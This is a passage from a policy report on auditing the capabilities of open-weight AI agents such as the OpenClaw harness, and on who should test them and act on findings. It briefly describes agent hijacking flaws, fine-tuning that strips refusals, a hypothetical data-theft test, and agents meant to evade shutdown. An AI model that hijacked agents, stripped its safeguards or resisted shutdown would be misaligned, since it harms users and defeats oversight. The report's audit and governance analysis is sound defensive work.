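The code history records each change to the public harness, so it is the best source for the harness row of the table. Commits fell by more than half from May to June, but the number of commits is a poor measure of their importance, since one edited prompt can matter more than a thousand interface fixes. The history also omits private changes and does not show which version anyone runs. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 projects derived from OpenClaw and found that their changes were concentrated in security, execution and deployment. An auditor who follows only the main repository could therefore miss changes that greatly affect a capability test.

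Inference hosts could see more agent activity than anyone else. Each request from an agent contains the harness's instructions, the available tools and the results so far, so a host could notice that thousands of OpenClaw users had moved to a new model within a week. But a host sees only its own customers' requests, may have promised not to read them, and learns nothing about models that people run on their own computers. If a harness switches between hosts during a task, each host sees only part of the task.

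Some models carry a fingerprint, a pattern in the weights or answers that their derivatives tend to inherit. It could help an auditor establish that a renamed model on a registry descends from GLM-5.3, and so which earlier findings are relevant. Heavy retraining or merging may erase the fingerprint, and Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can remove the labels that developers build into weights to mark AI-generated text. A fingerprint also shows only ancestry, so a derivative that carries one could still be much more dangerous than the original, or barely work.

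Incident reports come closest to showing what agents do in the world, but they depend on somebody noticing. The Hacktron researchers tried their image attack on several companies, sending thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the companies' software, but they know of only one company, Shopify, that detected it. Many other reports are false alarms. By 30 April OpenClaw had received 1,309 security reports in under four months, and its maintainers had closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 labelled critical. The maintainers were judging reports about their own software, though Steinberger's examples, such as a report that "plugins execute code", sound weak.

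### Why counts of exposed installations differ

Researchers can also scan the internet for OpenClaw installations that answer outside requests. The published counts differ by a factor of ten or more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* and the Russian magazine Xakep both cite the security company SecurityScorecard. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) and a Claw Times headline also give totals, but these two sites are less reliable.

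| Count | What the source describes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Misconfigured installations exposed to the internet, February 2026 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 135,000 | Exposed installations | Claw Times |
| More than 220,000 | Installations reachable from the internet, SecurityScorecard's first figure | Xakep |
| About 245,000 | Publicly accessible servers exposed to four flaws, May 2026 | ClawSpiral |
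| More than 780,000 | Installations reachable from the internet, a later figure | Xakep |

OpenClaw was growing quickly, which probably explains part of the increase, but differing definitions explain more of it. An installation reachable from the internet may still require a password, and one that requires a password may still run a version with a known flaw. In January the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly checked a few dozen reachable installations by hand and found eight completely open. *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a blog post by flyingpenguin, claims that 63% of reachable installations run without authentication, but the origin of that figure is unclear.

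Counting methods could widen the gap further. A scanner counts internet addresses, and one installation can appear under several addresses over a month. A running total of every address seen will therefore exceed a count taken on one day. Some of the addresses may also belong to decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

All of these counts leave out installations that accept connections only from their own computer. Xakep describes OpenClaw's default as open to every network in one passage and as local only in another. The default may have changed between versions. Installations that scans cannot detect may still be vulnerable. ClawJacked, the flaw disclosed in February, let attackers take over agents that accepted only local connections, because the attack ran in the owner's browser.

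These counts give a capability auditor a rough idea of how many agents an outsider might hijack. They are a poor estimate of how many agents exist, and an even less reliable sample of what people run, because they over-represent careless owners and rented servers.

### The Trail of Bits audit and the spread of fixes

In September 2026 the OpenClaw team announced the results of a security audit by Trail of Bits. The available details come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the team's own post, so they should be read with some caution. The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The team fixed all those it could act on in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS (long-term support).

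The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a joint programme of OpenAI and Trail of Bits. A Trail of Bits engineer typically spends a week on a project's code, uses AI models to look for flaws, checks the results and helps write fixes. Trail of Bits' engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI also supports the OpenClaw foundation and employs Steinberger, so the audit was not fully independent of the project.

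Several of the flaws involved permissions. Some limits did not carry over from one step of a request to the next. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another, or let a running agent keep access that its owner had withdrawn. These are hard problems in any program that works unattended for hours, and the maintainers' ability to fix them centrally is an advantage. The maintainers released a fix for ClawJacked less than 24 hours after Oasis Security reported it, according to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026). Steinberger says that two people now handle each release and that automated tests run agent tasks on every proposed change. An auditor's fixed task set would fit well in these tests if the tasks could stay private.

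Users have to install the fix themselves, and there is little evidence on how quickly they do. In February, Particle.news' *OpenClaw’s Viral Rise Collides With Security Reality as SecureClaw Debuts* summarised reports that attackers were still exploiting old versions after the January repairs. In July, NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2237* (2026), a security notice for a collection of Linux software, still listed fixes from a May version of OpenClaw as waiting to be added, so users who relied on that collection could not get them there, however promptly they updated. Neither source gives the share of installations that run a repaired version, which auditors need. The foundation could estimate it by asking users to report their version anonymously. Until it does, auditors should keep findings about old versions in force, because some people are surely still running them.

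Updating can also invalidate a capability finding. Version 2026.8.1 (OpenClaw 2.0) changed memory, skills, models and plug-ins as well as security, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw rolls out system-wide overhaul, updates security controls across agent platform* (2026). A user who installs it for the 24 repairs gets a substantially different harness. The long-term support release is probably a smaller change, so a cautious auditor could recommend it to people who want the repairs during the re-test.

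Trail of Bits looked for ways to abuse OpenClaw's code and did not measure what assembled agents could do, so the exercise was not a capability audit. The same 24 flaws would be present with a weak model run at home or the most capable closed model, although the two agents could do very different amounts of harm. Repairing every flaw would protect the parent from attackers, but it would not stop a criminal from using a well-secured copy of OpenClaw to attack someone else.

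### When agents change the conditions of the test

An audit can go out of date even if every part of the agent stays the same. Tse and colleagues note that a change in a model's surroundings can significantly alter the risk it poses while its capabilities remain constant. Agents now cause some of those changes by finding flaws, writing and repairing software, leaving material online for other agents to read, and increasingly dealing with one another. A test built on last year's internet may therefore measure success in conditions that no longer exist, partly because of what agents have done since.

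PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, is a good example. Its maintainers had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), researchers began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and had identified an exploitable vulnerability by 11 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two months of coordinated work that followed. The PHP Foundation released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, a day early because details had leaked. Versions 8.1 and older will not get official fixes.

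A simulated network might include an ordinary PHP server from September. An agent that failed to get past it then might succeed in November after reading about the flaw, even with the same model and harness. That success would be relevant to the many websites that have not updated, but would overstate the danger to those that have. Tom's Hardware notes that one could also argue the flaw was effectively harmless until AI made it exploitable. AI tools created the danger and also helped to remove it, and the net effect depends on how fast website owners update.

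Reid and colleagues describe a wider version of the problem for agents that interact on the open internet. Failures there can emerge from a whole population of agents that no single organisation's controls cover, and it is no longer safe to assume that the other party is human. An agent that passed a test against human customer service staff might behave differently when most of the staff are agents too. If many of those agents share one open-weight model, they may also share its flaws and fail together.

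There is good reason to keep two sets of tasks after release, so that changes in an agent's capability aren't confused with changes in risk. An agent that fails a task in September and succeeds in November may have gained information rather than ability. A frozen set, run without internet access, shows whether the agent itself has changed, which a constantly updated test could not. A second set, rebuilt every few months with current software, defences and public information, shows what the agent could achieve now. If scores rise only on the second set, the cause is probably a change in the agent's surroundings.

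Other remedies change the agent's surroundings. OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the short period in which organisations can use advanced models to find and fix their flaws before attackers have equally good models. Using this period to make repairs makes sense for PHP, where maintainers could release a fix, but it offers less to people who run old versions or abandoned software. For organisations whose agents deal with strangers' agents, one option Reid and colleagues examine is to limit what the agents may do. This also keeps an audit's findings valid for longer, because an agent that can reach only three known services is exposed to fewer changes than one that can browse the whole web. The parent could do the same by limiting the agent to the inbox, the school calendar and Telegram, although a criminal would have no reason to accept such a limit.

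## Auditing when no one publishes the weights or runs the agent

To test an agent, an auditor needs a copy of it or help from someone who controls one. The auditor may have neither in the third degree of decentralisation, where a model has no single publisher or an agent has no operator. Strangers have already trained sizeable models together over the internet, but agents that fund and run themselves without human help are still mostly proposals.

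### How strangers train a model together

During training, a model's weights change slightly after each batch of text. In a data centre, thousands of processors share these changes over very fast connections. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

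The solution is to exchange less data, and less often. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes how participants did this for a model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant began a round with a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 20 minutes. They then uploaded a compressed summary of how the weights had changed, less than 1/146 the size of the full set of changes. Everyone downloaded a selection of these summaries, averaged them and applied the result, so all the copies matched again before the next round. The exchange took about 70 seconds.

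Participants could join without approval and earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A program called a validator checked whether each contribution improved the model's predictions. It penalised participants whose changes helped more on random text than on their assigned text, since this suggested that they had copied someone else's work. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, averaging about 17 per round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so they were unlikely to be hobbyists.

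Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "decentralised" only for training on a community's computers with no central coordinator. They found no fully decentralised system in July 2025. Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but its validator chose which contributions to use, the contributions passed through one company's storage service, and the developers adjusted the training settings when progress stalled. An auditor could therefore still have contacted the developers or the storage company.

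### The largest runs

The number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) in a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The table applies this formula to four runs. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, reported the figures for its own model, and the others come from Lidin and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
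|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience, from Nous Research's Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Anyone can download the last three models and check their size and scores, but the token counts come from the developers' reports. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. In a March 2026 press release, the company promised to publish the weights from a training run it had just begun.

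In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did not close the gap. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the ability of these models, since Consilience has four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

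For now, an attacker would gain far more by downloading GLM-5.3 than by using any of these models. This could change, since Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that developers can gather enough computers to do so this decade. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B used but well below today's frontier.

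### When an auditor could test such a model

A jointly trained model may have no moment of release. Every participant in the Covenant run held the complete current model, so dozens of strangers had the weights before training finished. An auditor with suitable hardware could join a similar run and test the model as it develops. Other auditors would have to wait for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one.

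At the average participation and pace that Lidin and colleagues report, the main phase of training would take about 80 days without interruptions. That would give an auditor time to test the model a quarter of the way through, halfway through and at the end, and look for abilities that are approaching a threshold.

However, testing an unfinished model may understate what it will soon be able to do. The Covenant team ended training with a short phase on higher-quality text, which improved results on harder tasks. They then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, using another 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% as much text as in the original training. An auditor should therefore fine-tune each checkpoint in a similar way before testing it.

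A worrying result from a checkpoint test might not stop the run. The Covenant developers could have switched off the validator and the rewards, but participants would have kept their copies and could have continued if they had enough hardware. In the fully decentralised systems that Kryś and colleagues discuss, computers coordinate directly with one another and reorganise when some drop out, so there is no obvious place to intervene. The test would then mainly give defenders early warning.

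### Models that no participant holds

Some developers want to prevent participants from ever having the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026), by researchers at Pluralis, explains that if contributors can keep a copy of the weights, nobody has to pay to use the model, and no income repays the cost of training. The paper proposes dividing the model into consecutive stages on different participants' computers, so that users could send it requests only through the network.

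A participant could still leave and rejoin repeatedly, collecting a different stage each time. To prevent this, the network keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage doubles its output and the next halves its input, which leaves the final answer unchanged. Later, the first stage also triples its output and the next also divides its input by three. Someone who combines the old first stage with the new second stage then multiplies by two and divides by six, and gets the wrong result. The real system uses random matrices instead of single numbers. If *V* holds the last weights of one stage and *U* the first weights of the next, the network replaces them with *VT* and *T*⁻¹*U*, whose product is still *VU*.

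Long and colleagues tested the method on two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were practically the same as before. When the researchers joined stages from different times, retraining the combined model to repair it took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch. Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* claims that extraction would cost more than the original training, which goes beyond that result. The protection also depends on no attacker controlling more than a small share of the computers.

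One company may be able to obtain a whole model even when hundreds of people take part in training it. *Agora* (2026), the technical report on Pluralis-8B, describes a model divided into seven stages, and Pluralis counts 330 contributing machines over the run. But a copy of Pluralis' public dashboard from May 2026 shows the company operating 92% of the computing power at that point, so it could very probably have assembled every stage. An auditor should find out who owns the computers before accepting that nobody holds the whole model.

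If nobody holds a complete copy of the weights, the auditor is in much the same position as an outsider testing a closed model, except that no developer can provide a version without refusals. A hash of the weights is of little use, because it changes whenever they do, even if the model behaves exactly as before. The auditor would instead have to rerun a fixed set of tasks at intervals. Private test tasks could also leak, since the participant running the model's first stage would ordinarily receive their text.

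The arrangement has one safety advantage. Attackers without the weights cannot fine-tune them privately, so the worst-case test matters less unless the network itself sells fine-tuning.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent without an operator still needs a computer, a model and money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. An agent at the first level relies on a human sponsor. At the second it earns enough to cover its costs, at the third it can also replace copies of itself faster than others shut them down, and at the fourth it can adapt its own code and strategies as conditions change. Qu and colleagues believe fully independent agents could arrive soon, but acknowledge that none exists yet.

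The examples Qu and colleagues give are much more limited. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In Spore.fun, agents with wallets compete and produce new agents. Qu and colleagues treat both as partial cases and say that most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies. They do not document who could spend from the wallets or turn off the servers in either case, so neither is good evidence of an agent beyond human control.

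*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval but does not make the agent harder to shut down. Whoever administers the server can still shut it down. An auditor should therefore establish who controls the server, the wallet, the code and the account that supplies the model. The developer may have deliberately kept a good deal of control. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet or part of their income with their developers, and a developer who shares the wallet can withdraw the money.

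### Whether an agent could keep itself running

There is little evidence on how well agents can earn money. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects such as animation and architectural design, in which the Manus agent completed about 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. At that rate, an agent would have to pay for the computing on 40 attempts for each project it completed. The result predates most of 2026's models, so it does not show that current agents would do as badly. An average over many kinds of work is also a weak test of whether an agent could fund itself, because the agent needs only one kind of work that pays.

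Qu and colleagues also describe an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They quote a claim by the model developer MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. The $32 difference is not a reliable estimate of what an agent would have left for other expenses, because the two figures describe different systems. The income figure also comes from a LinkedIn post, and the cost figure from a company promoting its model. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's income and costs together.

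Reliability over long periods may be a bigger obstacle. An agent with a 99% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days but only about a 3% chance of lasting a year. Reid and colleagues say that agents struggle most where feedback is slow, including in long-range planning, because early errors affect every later step. Good scores on short programming tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent could run a business for months. An agent that can recover from mistakes would last longer, so an auditor should measure both when an agent first fails and whether it recovers.

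Evaluators can test earning, budgeting and recovery separately with fake money in a sealed environment. Passing each test would not show that the agent could do all three at once, and a simulation may leave out obstacles such as identity checks, suspended accounts and people who notice something odd. A failure would be equally hard to interpret if the simulation offered fewer ways to earn money than the real economy.

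### What remote attestation can establish

Some agents run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to keep even the server's owner from reading or altering the program inside, though the owner can usually still cut the power. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents that use blockchains, lists these environments among several ways to assure people that an agent is working correctly.

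Outsiders can check such an agent through remote attestation. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the hash matches that of a published program, outsiders have good evidence that the hidden computer is running that program, provided the hardware is sound and the manufacturer is trustworthy.

Attestation is useful to a capability auditor mainly because the hash can show that a hidden agent runs the same program as a copy tested elsewhere. The hash does not reveal what the program can do. If the auditor has tested the same harness, weights and skills, the findings probably apply to the hidden agent too. They may not if the attestation covers only the harness and the model runs on another company's server. The hash also does not cover later changes in memory, such as when the agent reads new instructions or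 downloads a skill. If nobody has published the program, the auditor learns only that an unknown program has not changed.

### Which audit steps remain

How much of an ordinary audit survives depends mostly on whether the auditor can obtain or rebuild the parts.

| Case | Recording the parts | Testing | Worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained model with public weights | A hash of each checkpoint | A private copy, during and after training | Possible |
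| Model that no participant holds | The code and training data if public, but no lasting hash of the weights | Requests through the network | Only if the network offers it |
| Agent without an operator, built from known public parts | The published parts, with attestation if available, but probably not the current memory | A rebuilt copy with substitute memory | Possible if the weights are public |
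| Agent whose program is unknown | Only what outsiders can see | Observation of what it does | Impossible |

In the last case, everything the agent visibly achieves is evidence of ability, but its failures reveal little, because nobody knows what it was trying to do. The auditor can also build the strongest comparable agent from public parts and test it. If the unknown agent then does something the auditor's version cannot, the auditor should raise the estimate of the unknown agent's ability and look for the part the auditor's version lacks.

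## Who has to test and who can act on the result

Most agents are easier to deal with than an unknown program on a rented server, because someone published the weights, someone maintains the harness and someone set the agent up. But a finding changes nothing until one of these people acts on it, and each controls only part of the agent.

Suppose an auditor asks an open-weight model to steal a secret file from a simulated network. The capability threshold is a 50% success rate. The results below are invented.

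| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 12% | 24% |
| OpenClaw | 22% | 56% |

Only one of the four configurations crosses the threshold. Replacing OpenClaw or removing the skill brings its score below 50%, and using a weaker model probably would too. The skill is a legitimate guide for professionals companies hire to test their own networks. The publisher, the maintainers and the skill's author can therefore each argue that one of the others should act.

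### What each party can do about the finding

The company that published the weights was the only party that could have acted before anyone else had them. It could have tested the model with public harnesses and skills, including after fine-tuning it for hacking, and delayed or staged the release. It can still train the next version differently, warn users and refuse suspicious requests on its own servers, but it cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

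OpenClaw's maintainers can test each version of the harness and are well placed to find out why the skill works much better in it than in the simple harness. Perhaps OpenClaw recovers from failed commands that end a run in the simple harness. The maintainers could remove that feature, but it also helps the family's agent with ordinary work, and an attacker could restore it in a fork. A milder change would be to ask for the user's approval before any network scan. That would protect people whose agents an attacker had hijacked, but an attacker who owned the agent would approve the scan.

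The skill's author probably has no budget for testing. They can rewrite or delete the skill, but that does not affect copies already on other people's computers. ClawHub can test skills in bulk, remove a listing or limit downloads to people who prove who they are, though removing this skill would also take it away from security staff who use it for defence. Hugging Face has similar powers over altered copies of the model. Tse and colleagues regard such platforms and deployers as the main parties still able to check identities and monitor use once weights are public. They also cite evidence that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over to the derivatives people upload.

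An inference host can act more precisely than anyone else. It could look for this combination of harness and skill in the requests it receives, and block those requests without affecting other OpenClaw users. The host can also test the model in the exact form it serves. An attacker might evade the block by rewording the skill, changing hosts or buying the hardware to run the model.

Only the deployer can see the whole configuration. A parent or a company could remove the skill or restrict network access within minutes, but only after hearing about the finding. Few deployers could repeat the test, and a criminal would see the result as a reason to use the configuration.

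A government institute can test the whole combination, using tasks that are too dangerous to publish, and warn all the other parties at once. The UK AI Security Institute does this kind of testing, but it is not a regulator and cannot order anyone to remove a skill or withhold a model.

There is little sign that these parties coordinate. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) checked public evidence about OpenClaw and the services around it against 64 functions that a well-governed society of agents would need. At most 19% were present, and nothing linked them together. The score is low partly because the functions come from a sociological theory of human societies and include "kinship and socialization". The lack of coordination is a more useful finding, because in the example at least three parties must respond to the same report.

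### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that contain them. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B, the model that strangers trained together with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would meet this test, but INTELLECT-1 is below the compute threshold at 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

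The provider of a model is usually the organisation that developed it and put it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, gives providers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
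- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model, and if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. Those two duties would help a capability auditor most. Article 53 still requires the publisher of an ordinary open model to describe what it trained the model on, but not to document what the model can do.

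The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models with such risk face additional obligations. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the compliance guide *GPAI models*. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

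If the model in the example took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its publisher had no clear duty under the Act to run the auditor's test. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it, and the audit could be used as evidence. But the 56% is an agent's score, so the Commission would have to judge how much of it to attribute to the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and require measures that reduce risk. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. None of these powers would retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

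The rules may not cover volunteers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that placing a model on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The rules therefore probably cover a company that gives away weights to attract customers, but not a hobbyist with no business. Under one of the Act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, putting components in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from them.

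Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that when several people develop a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator but can be the group itself. The provider is much harder to identify in a training network with no coordinator.

### Modifiers and harness maintainers under the Act

Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, the limit would be 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier can't estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

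Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than these limits, including the light retraining that can remove a model's refusals. The person who makes the most dangerous version of a model may therefore have no duties as its provider. PPC Land describes the one-third limit as indicative, so the Commission could perhaps treat a change that used little compute as significant if it greatly improved hacking ability, but a modifier could not be sure in advance whether it would.

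The Act probably imposes no duties on the maintainers of a free harness like OpenClaw. They do not train a model, so they do not have a model provider's duties. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company that builds somebody else's model into a system for the EU market takes on the duties for the system, while the upstream provider keeps those for the model. But OpenClaw's maintainers leave the choice of model to its users. The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

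The foundation's business edition is a harder case, because software that someone sells or otherwise profits from can lose the open-source exceptions. A maintainer could also become a model provider by accident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a model's publisher has explicitly excluded use in the EU, anyone who builds the model into a system for the EU market becomes its provider.

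The other parties have few duties relevant to this finding. The author of a skill does not have a model provider's duties, because a skill is not a model. Whoever uploads a model remains its provider, so Hugging Face does not take on those duties by hosting the files. An inference host that runs a model unaltered probably does not take them on either. The Act's duties for deployers mainly concern high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and do not apply to personal, non-professional use like the parent's.

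### American state laws and Singapore's advice

American state laws on frontier models also depend on size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of that much computation, and the model in the example used about 1/30. The Act's heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois frontier law also have size thresholds that probably exclude volunteers.

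These thresholds spare small developers much paperwork, and large training runs are a reasonable place to look for dangerous models. But the thresholds are a poor guide to what an assembled agent can do. In the example, a text file that cost almost nothing to write raised the score by 34 points.

Singapore has issued voluntary guidance for people who install the agent. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study that the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published on 14 May, lists practices that users "can consider adopting". It draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, and recommends stronger safeguards for businesses than for personal experiments.

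Much of the advice to users is about limiting the agent. Users should run OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated cloud environment, split work between several agents with narrow roles, and keep the emergency stop, the logs and the rules for outgoing connections where the agent cannot change them. Before deployment, they should write down specific risk scenarios and what counts as a pass or fail. They should then attempt forbidden actions to check that the controls work. For example, if a user asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", it should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval.

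A company that followed this advice would be much less likely to be harmed by the configuration in the example, because the agent could not reach unfamiliar networks. But the company might never learn that the agent could break into one, because most of the recommended tests check whether the safeguards hold. The parent would struggle to follow even the basic advice. IMDA advises against giving OpenClaw sensitive personal data or installing it on a main computer that contains such data, but the parent's agent reads the family inbox.

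### Three tiers of governance and what nobody can do

How far a deployer's precautions reach depends on whose agents it deals with. In an August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, distinguish three tiers.

Under singular governance, one organisation, such as a bank, controls every agent and could remove the skill from all its computers on the day it heard about the finding. Under federated governance, several organisations share rules, for instance in an online marketplace. The marketplace's operator could ban the configuration and expel members who used it. But each member sees only its own agents, so no member can test the combined system alone, and the study recommends a shared test environment. In open environments, agents interact with strangers' agents, and there is no central authority. An organisation can restrict its own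 agents and treat all others as untrustworthy, but it cannot make anyone else remove the skill.

The study identifies several things that no existing party can do in the third tier:

- Nobody can issue identities to all agents, or withdraw them. The technical standards exist, but there is no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that gives websites the certificates behind secure connections.
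- Nobody runs a reputation system that can withstand an agent vouching for itself under many names.
- Nobody can halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.
- Nobody can watch the whole population of agents for groups that are gaining dangerous abilities.

The lack of identities matters most for an audit because an auditor who finds a fault in an agent has no list of owners to notify, as a carmaker does when it finds a faulty brake. On MoltBook, the social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

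Reid and colleagues identify these gaps but do not recommend laws to close them. Their analysis would not cover the parent's agent arranging a lift to school with another family's agent, because no organisation would be involved.

### Where the duty should fall

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), concludes that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can make agents safe alone. It does not settle who should pay for a test or be held responsible for skipping one. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful changes to an open model as an open question.

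One argument for making weight publishers responsible for testing is that publication is irreversible, so somebody has to test beforehand, and the publisher usually has the most expertise and computing power. There are also fewer publishers than deployers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 commercial agents they studied relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. But a publisher cannot test with a skill that nobody has written yet. It can leave a safety margin, but a careful publisher could still have released this model in good faith, because it scored 22% in OpenClaw without the skill, below the 23% warning level calculated earlier for a 50% threshold.

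Registries and hosts are better placed to respond to new combinations because they remain involved after release, but a duty to test everything would be too much for them. Testing each of ClawHub's roughly 68,000 skills ten times, on one task with one model, would cost nearly $3 million if each attempt cost as much as DeepSeek's did in the AI research study by Li, Yang and colleagues. A duty to act on credible findings would cost far less, but it would still give a few companies considerable power over which security tools people may read. A duty to monitor would require hosts to inspect private requests. Published criteria and a right of appeal would do more to limit the companies' power than to protect privacy.

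The argument for making deployers test is that they choose the parts, grant the permissions and receive the benefit. This is persuasive for a business whose agent deals with customers. A duty to test does little against misuse, because someone already planning a crime will ignore it, and it would require a parent who deploys an agent to do more testing than any family could.

Publicly funded testers do not sell the products they test, and they can examine combinations of software from different companies. But they may lack the capacity to follow thousands of projects, and public bodies make serious mistakes too, as the UK AI Security Institute's containment failure shows. A government might also keep quiet about an ability that its intelligence services wanted to use.

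The most common objection to any of these duties is that they would overburden volunteers. If each of OpenClaw's 106 releases before version 2.0 had required a week of testing, the developers would have had to fit 106 weeks of tests into 33 weeks. Many of the contributors are newcomers who would probably leave if a small code change made them legally responsible for a capability audit. Exempting volunteers would avoid this harm, but it would also exempt the author of the skill in the example. A duty to respond might be a fair compromise. Maintainers and authors of popular skills would have to keep a working contact address, read credible findings and publish a reply, but not run any tests.

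A related worry is that the cost of compliance would concentrate power. A large company can afford an expensive audit more easily than a university group can, and if small publishers stopped releasing weights, everyone would depend more on a few closed providers. Tse and colleagues list spreading power more widely as one of the main benefits of open weights. The best response is free public testing for small publishers, though some concern would remain because the testers would gain influence over what people release.

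On balance, the duty to test should be separate from the duty to act. Large publishers of model weights should run worst-case tests before release, because testing afterwards would be too late. Public testers should look for dangerous combinations of models, harnesses and skills, since no private party has much reason to. Registries, hosts and commercial deployers should then act on the findings that concern them. In the example, a public tester would have found the combination, hosts would have blocked it, and ClawHub would have limited access to the skill. Someone running the model on their own hardware could still have used the combination.

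### Who pays, and how the auditor stays independent

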